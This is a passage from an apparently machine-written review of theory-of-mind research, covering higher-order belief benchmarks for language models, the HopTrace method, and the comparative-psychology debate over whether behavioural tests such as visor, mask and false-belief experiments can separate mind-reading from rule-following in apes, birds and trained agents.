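Extended thinking roughly tripled accuracy on fourth-order questions, so the low scores without it do not reflect the models' limits. The models did far better than people on these questions, but the comparison is unfair because the human participants answered questions about three stories and could not reread them. Developers trained these models for many purposes, so the results do not show how much reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions would add.

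When You and colleagues offered seven options instead of asking for an open answer, Claude Opus 5.5's score on the same 900 questions rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%. You and colleagues suggest that options provide cues and allow a model to eliminate wrong answers. Elimination alone seems unlikely to explain a score of 92.4%, because the wrong options could include the object's real location and the answers to shallower questions. A score from one format is therefore a poor measure of what such a model can do.

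HopToM may also have its own shortcut. Its higher-order questions depend on events further back in the story, so the answer to a fifth-order question depends on one of the earliest events. You and colleagues think this may be why two of the models did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth. A model that names an early location can be right by luck, as in the kitchen example.

To see what goes wrong, the researchers examined two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, as they answered directly. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's mistakes and 50% of Qwen's repeated the answer to a shallower question. The researchers then blocked each model from using one paragraph of the story at a time. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event made the answer more than 100,000 times less likely on average, while hiding paragraphs that settled only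 the shallower beliefs had little effect. When the model had given a shallower answer, the paragraph that settled the shallower belief usually mattered most. The models therefore rely on specific evidence from the story, but often on evidence for the wrong character's view.

With a method called HopTrace, You and colleagues avoided much of this by dividing the work. A language model reads the story once and lists each event with who saw it and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then finds the latest event that settles the question. With this method and extended thinking, the four models averaged 83.2% on fourth-order questions and 85.8% on fifth-order ones, well above the 60.5% and 57.9% in the table. When the researchers supplied correct lists for 90 of the questions, the program answered every one correctly, so the remaining mistakes on those questions came from the language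 models' lists.

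## Can behaviour separate mind-reading from rule-following?

HopTrace's program can answer questions about nested beliefs from a list of who saw what, without any concept of belief. Comparative psychologists have long argued over whether chimpanzees that outwit a rival also do so without a concept of belief, and whether their behaviour could ever settle the question. Trained agents raise the same problem, because most of the evidence about them is also behavioural.

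### Povinelli and Vonk's argument

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that the usual experiments cannot settle it. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A chimpanzee cannot observe what a rival knows. It has to infer this from something it can observe, such as which way the rival faced when the food was hidden.
2. To benefit from the inference, it must also expect a rival with that knowledge to act in a certain way, such as by going for the food.
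3. A chimpanzee that has learned to expect the same act directly from the way the rival faced will make the same prediction.
4. Whenever mind-reading explains a success, a behaviour rule based on the same cues therefore explains it too.

In *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, Roche describes a child who expects her dog to run after a bone. She may notice that the dog's eyes are open and that nothing blocks its view, conclude that it sees the bone, and expect it to run because dogs chase bones they see. Or she may have learned that dogs with open eyes and a clear line to a bone run after it. Roche calls the second explanation *complementary* to the first because it relies on the same observations.

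Povinelli and Vonk applied this argument to the experiment in which Hare and colleagues let a dominant chimpanzee watch food being hidden, then replaced it with one that had not watched. The subordinate might reason that the newcomer doesn't know where the food is, or it might expect a rival to go after food only if that rival was present and facing it earlier. More controls would not separate these explanations, because each control adds a cue that a longer rule can include.

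Povinelli and Vonk expected chimpanzees to form abstract categories, such as "threat display" for pursed lips and bristling hair, and to predict what usually follows, rather than merely connect single stimuli to single responses. They also rejected the argument that chimpanzees probably have theory of mind because they are closely related to humans. Closely related species can differ in their abilities; some bats, for example, echolocate although their closest relatives do not. The argument from relatedness cannot apply to artificial networks, which share no ancestry with humans.

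The argument does not apply to ordinary shortcuts, which behavioural tests can rule out one at a time. For example, the coordinate rule in the monkey world ignores walls, which an agent would need to consider to work out what the dominant sees, so adding a wall shows whether the agent is using that rule. Behavioural tests cannot rule out the complementary rule, because it passes every test that a mind-reader passes.

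### One belief or many rules

The main reply to the argument is that explanations without theory of mind are uneconomical because they need a new rule for almost every result. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call raised this objection, as van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) recount in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*.

Suppose there are four cues from which a subordinate can tell that its rival knows where some food is, and three ways it might respond: stay away, distract the rival or move the food. Separate rules require a link from every cue to every response, or 4 × 3 = 12 links. If the cues instead feed into a single estimate, "the rival knows", and the responses depend on that estimate, 4 + 3 = 7 links are enough. The two arrangements also lead to different behaviour. If a subordinate with the single estimate learns a fifth cue while deciding whether to stay away, it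 should immediately use that cue when deciding whether to move food, whereas one with separate rules would have to learn that link separately.

Success across many new situations is therefore evidence for a single estimate. But that estimate could be "this rival has had a clear view of the food" rather than "this rival knows where the food is", since both save the same number of links. Povinelli and Vonk accepted that one could imagine data that mental states would explain more simply, but they thought behavioural categories were enough to explain everything chimpanzees had been seen to do. They added that mind-reading is not the simpler explanation, since a chimpanzee that infers knowledge from a rival's gaze must also recognise gaze.

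Sceptics of mind-reading can explain any result by writing a new rule afterwards, but such rules don't predict the next result. If they propose one general rule instead, they have to accept that the subject keeps a record of what each rival last saw. Those who favour mind-reading have to accept that a subject could keep such a record, and pass any number of tests, without representing anything as a mental state.

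### The opaque-visor test

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different kind of experiment, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one, and finds that she can see through the blue bucket when it is over her head but not through the red one. She then meets two people, one in each bucket, and can beg from either. The colours are arbitrary, and she has never seen how anyone behaves in these buckets, so she cannot have learned a rule from watching others. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that she represents that person as seeing her. Penn and Povinelli's version uses visors that look equally opaque from a distance.

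Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) report in *The goggles experiment* that chimpanzees failed the visor version. They tried two other versions at a sanctuary in Uganda. In one, 25 chimpanzees learned either that a mask was opaque or that they could see through it. An experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards an object. The chimpanzees looked in the same direction as her in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. In a similar experiment, 18-month-old infants did distinguish between two blindfolds.

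In the other version, which involved competition, a person sat between two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a chimpanzee reach for it. One box had a solid lid and the other a mesh lid, which the chimpanzees had looked through while it was open. Once closed, both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees, but the person could still see through the mesh. The 18 chimpanzees chose the box with the solid lid in about 56% of trials, significantly more than half, and did not improve with practice.

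Karg and colleagues also ran trials in which the person left the room, and the preference disappeared. But these trials paired the solid lid with a transparent one, not with the mesh. The chimpanzees might therefore have preferred solid lids to mesh ones even with nobody watching.

In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the test with a false-belief task for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape experienced a fabric barrier that was either opaque or translucent up close. The two barriers looked identical from afar. The apes then watched a video in which an actor saw an object go into one of two boxes and hid behind the barrier. While he was there, another character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The actor came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker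 recorded where each ape looked. The score was

(time on the first box − time on the other box) / (total time on both)

An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the other for one would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box, where the actor should falsely believe the object to be. The other apes showed no preference, as expected if they thought the actor had seen the object disappear. The difference between the groups was significant, but 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first.

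Both groups watched the same video, so a rule about the actor's behaviour alone cannot explain the difference between them. The title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* indicates that not every species that lives with humans passes such tests.

Even a clear success could still be explained by rule-following. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that the apes may only have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then applied a familiar rule about agents who can or can't see past an obstacle. Roche raises a related problem with another proposed test. An animal might notice its own experience and use it as one more cue, without attributing an experience to anyone else. In the visor test, it could follow the rule "people in the bucket that stayed light for me respond when I beg". By 2020, Povinelli had become more pessimistic and argued that comparative psychologists'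 current approaches were "doomed to failure".

### A visor test for trained agents

Michelson and colleagues left the visor test out of Standoff because it requires learning from very few examples. An agent with memory could still take a version of it. At the start of each episode, the agent would try on a red visor and a blue visor, one of which blocks its view. It would then meet a rival wearing one of the visors and facing some food.

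| What the agent experienced | Rival's visor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Red went dark, blue stayed clear | Red | Take the food |
| Red went dark, blue stayed clear | Blue | Leave the food |
| Blue went dark, red stayed clear | Red | Leave the food |
| Blue went dark, red stayed clear | Blue | Take the food |

The colours would have to change roles at random between episodes, so that the agent could not learn during training that red means opaque. When the rival wears red, the scene looks the same whatever the agent experienced earlier, so the agent has to use its memory of that experience to decide what to do.

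Before the test, the agent could practise with visors when alone and compete with rivals whose view is sometimes blocked by a wall, but it must not meet a rival in a visor. Otherwise it could learn from reward the rule "take the food if the rival wears the colour that blocked my view". The researchers would also have to stop the agent from learning during the test. Trials without a rival would show whether the agent just avoids food near a certain colour.

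An agent could fail for the uninteresting reason that it does not recognise the rival's visor as the object it wore itself. When an agent in a gridworld puts on a visor, its input may go blank, but when a rival does, a coloured square may appear on the map. Nothing in these inputs links the two, whereas a chimpanzee sees and handles the same bucket throughout. The agent should therefore see each visor on the ground, pick it up, and later see the rival pick it up. It might still fail, since networks in Standoff that processed the player's and the rival's information with the same connections did not generalise reliably to new belief states.

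### Fitting rival models

Researchers can also write each explanation as a program and compare its predictions with what the subjects did, including their mistakes. Animals rarely follow any theory perfectly, so the program needs a setting for how much they rely on it. With two options, a simple version is

*p* = *λq* + (1 − *λ*) × ½

where *q* is the theory's probability for one option, *λ* is how often the animal follows the theory, and *p* is the predicted probability that it chooses that option. If a theory always favours the solid lid, *q* is 1, and *λ* = 0.12 gives the 56% that Karg and colleagues observed.

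We can compare the theories by calculating how probable the data are under each. The 18 chimpanzees made 24 choices each, or 432 in total, and 56% of these is about 242. If the chimpanzees ignore their earlier experience of the mesh, each choice has a probability of 50%. The data are 1.12²⁴² × 0.88¹⁹⁰, or about 23, times as probable under the first theory. This overstates the evidence, because each animal's choices are not independent of one another and because *λ* was chosen to fit the data. A theory with adjustable settings needs to be tested on results that were not used to set them.

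Van der Vaart and colleagues used a simulation to ask whether birds without theory of mind could re-hide food as scrub-jays do. Their "virtual bird" has an imperfect memory of where it has hidden and recovered food. Its one learned rule about other birds is to hide food far from them. Other birds cause it stress, dominant ones more than subordinate ones, as does searching for food without finding it. Stress makes it hide more food and move what it has already hidden.

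When another bird watches, the virtual bird becomes stressed and moves its food. Later, it searches the many now-empty places where it remembers hiding food, becomes more stressed when it finds nothing, and moves still more food, although it does not remember being watched. Like real jays, the virtual birds moved more food if another bird had watched them, and still more if that bird was dominant. They also moved a larger share from the tray closer to the onlooker, because that tray held less food and led to more failed searches. One mechanism produced all three results, which answers Tomasello and Call's objection in this case. But van der Vaart and colleagues had set three parameters to match the real birds' behaviour.

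They also listed predictions that would test the model, including that any source of stress should make jays hide more food. Thom and Clayton (2013) tested this in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* by stealing the food eight jays had hidden, then giving them the empty tray and 40 peanuts. The jays hid no more peanuts than when they were given a tray they had never had food to hide in. In another experiment, jays hid food in a single tray, some in private and some in front of another bird, and later moved more of the food the other bird had seen them hide. The model does not explain this difference, since a failed search should affect all the food nearby.

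Thom and Clayton did not count how often the jays moved food while first hiding it, so they could not rule out that stress affects this behaviour. The model is still probably wrong about real jays, but it shows that the original results could have arisen without theory of mind. Researchers who train agents could use the same approach by building a simple program that reproduces an agent's choices, then looking for a situation in which the two should behave differently.

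*Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking* (Horschler, Berke and colleagues, 2022) compared several models with published experiments on what primates understand about seeing. A model with a human-like theory of mind could account for the results, and so could less complex models that attribute mental states, but simpler models that attribute none could not. In *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind* (2023), the same researchers studied how primates work out what others know from what they see. Michelson and colleagues report that this work used seven models and included a setting for how much the animals rely on their inferences.

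These comparisons are evidence against the rules that Horschler and colleagues tried. They cannot rule out a complementary rule, because renaming a variable from "sees the food" to "has a clear line to the food" does not change a program's predictions.

### Tracking knowledge instead of belief

Behaviour can, however, distinguish between some kinds of mind-reading. In *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) calculated the best strategy for an observer that can process only a limited amount of information. In their task, someone places an item in one of several boxes, and an actor may or may not see where. Sometimes the item then moves to a randomly chosen box without the actor noticing. The observer sees everything and has to predict which box the actor will choose.

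The observer already keeps track of the item's real location, *S*, for its own purposes. It also forms a summary, *Z*, of the other facts, *X*: where the item was first, whether the actor saw it there, and whether it has moved since. If *Y* is the actor's choice, the best summary

maximises *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *S*) while keeping *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *C*

The first quantity is how much the summary adds to the observer's prediction when the observer already knows the real location. The second is how much information the summary retains, which cannot exceed the observer's capacity *C*.

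In one of their examples, there are three boxes, the actor sees the hiding 20% of the time, and the item moves 5% of the time. Recording only whether the actor knows the item's location, which is true in 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of cases, takes the observer 0.70 bits on average. Recording which box the actor believes holds the item, if any, takes 1.04 bits. The extra information is useful only when the actor saw the hiding and the item then moved, which happens in 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of cases. An observer with little capacity therefore does better to track knowledge. Tracking beliefs becomes worthwhile when the observer has more capacity, or when actors often see the hiding and items often move.

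An observer that tracks only knowledge treats an actor with a false belief as ignorant, so it expects a random choice. Quillien and Taylor-Davies point out that nonhuman primates, young children and adults under mental strain make mistakes in the same cases. The apes that Kano and colleagues tested may be an exception. Those that had experienced the opaque barrier favoured the box where the actor had last seen the object, whereas an observer that tracks only knowledge should have no preference.

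Beliefs that are true by accident provide another test. Suppose a treat moves to another box and back while the rival cannot see. An observer that tracks beliefs expects the rival to go to the box with the treat, while one that tracks only knowledge expects it to choose at random. Standoff already contains such trials, so researchers would only have to analyse them separately from those in which the rival saw everything.

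### Whether the mechanism matters

Riemer and colleagues think machine learning researchers need not care whether an agent has an explicit model of other minds. An agent could be *model-based*, meaning it predicts what others will do and plans accordingly, or *model-free*, meaning it goes directly from its observations to an action. Both types can express the same behaviour. Riemer and colleagues argue that requiring an explicit model would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one.

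They are right about what the two types of agent can express. A table with one row for each of Standoff's 47,040 trials could store every choice that the hand-written player makes by tracking its rival's beliefs. But the table would have no entry for a trial with a sixth box, while the player's reasoning about beliefs would still apply. So two agents can behave identically in every situation tested and still differ in a new one. Knowing what an agent can express also isn't enough to predict which behaviour training will produce. The Standoff networks could represent a solution to every trial, yet they failed on belief states that were missing from their training.

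For this reason, others hold that the mechanism matters. Michelson and colleagues note that a network must fit its training data and also tend towards the right function outside it. Aru and colleagues argue that deep learning research on theory of mind should contribute mainly by studying what networks represent.

How much the mechanism matters depends on the rule an agent follows. If the rule is complementary to mind-reading, the agent acts as a mind-reader would in every situation, and someone who cares only about its behaviour can ignore the difference. If the rule leaves out a cue, the agent will make mistakes in some situations. Regret, the measure Riemer and colleagues propose, detects this only if the test includes one of those situations. Examining the network may reveal the problem sooner.

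### Fast and slow mind-reading in people

People do not always reason about beliefs either. The philosopher Andrews (2005) notes that Povinelli and Vonk think humans, like chimpanzees, predict behaviour from behavioural categories rather than from beliefs and desires. In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) propose that people have several systems for mind-reading, which use different models of the mind. They use this to explain why children's expectations about others' beliefs are inconsistent and why adults only sometimes reason about beliefs automatically.

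On this two-systems account, the fast system works roughly like the minimal theory of mind that Butterfill and Apperly described. It tracks which objects an agent has seen and where the agent last encountered each one. This is enough to predict that Sally will look for her marble where she left it. The fast system uses little working memory, but it cannot handle a false belief about what an object is. The slower system can handle such beliefs, but it takes more effort.

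A two-sided treat could test for this limit. Suppose a treat is gold on one side and grey on the other, and a rival that wants gold does not know this. The rival sees the treat go into box 1 with its gold side showing. The treat then moves to box 2 with only its grey side facing the rival. The rival last encountered this treat at box 2, so an observer with only the fast system should expect the rival to go there. But the rival thinks there are two treats, with the gold one still in box 1, so an observer that represents this belief should expect the rival to go to box 1.

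The apes' task concerned only where an object was, so the fast system would have been enough to pass it. Kano and colleagues say future experiments should test false beliefs about identity. Experiments on trained agents should do the same, and researchers can make sure that these agents see no two-sided objects in training.
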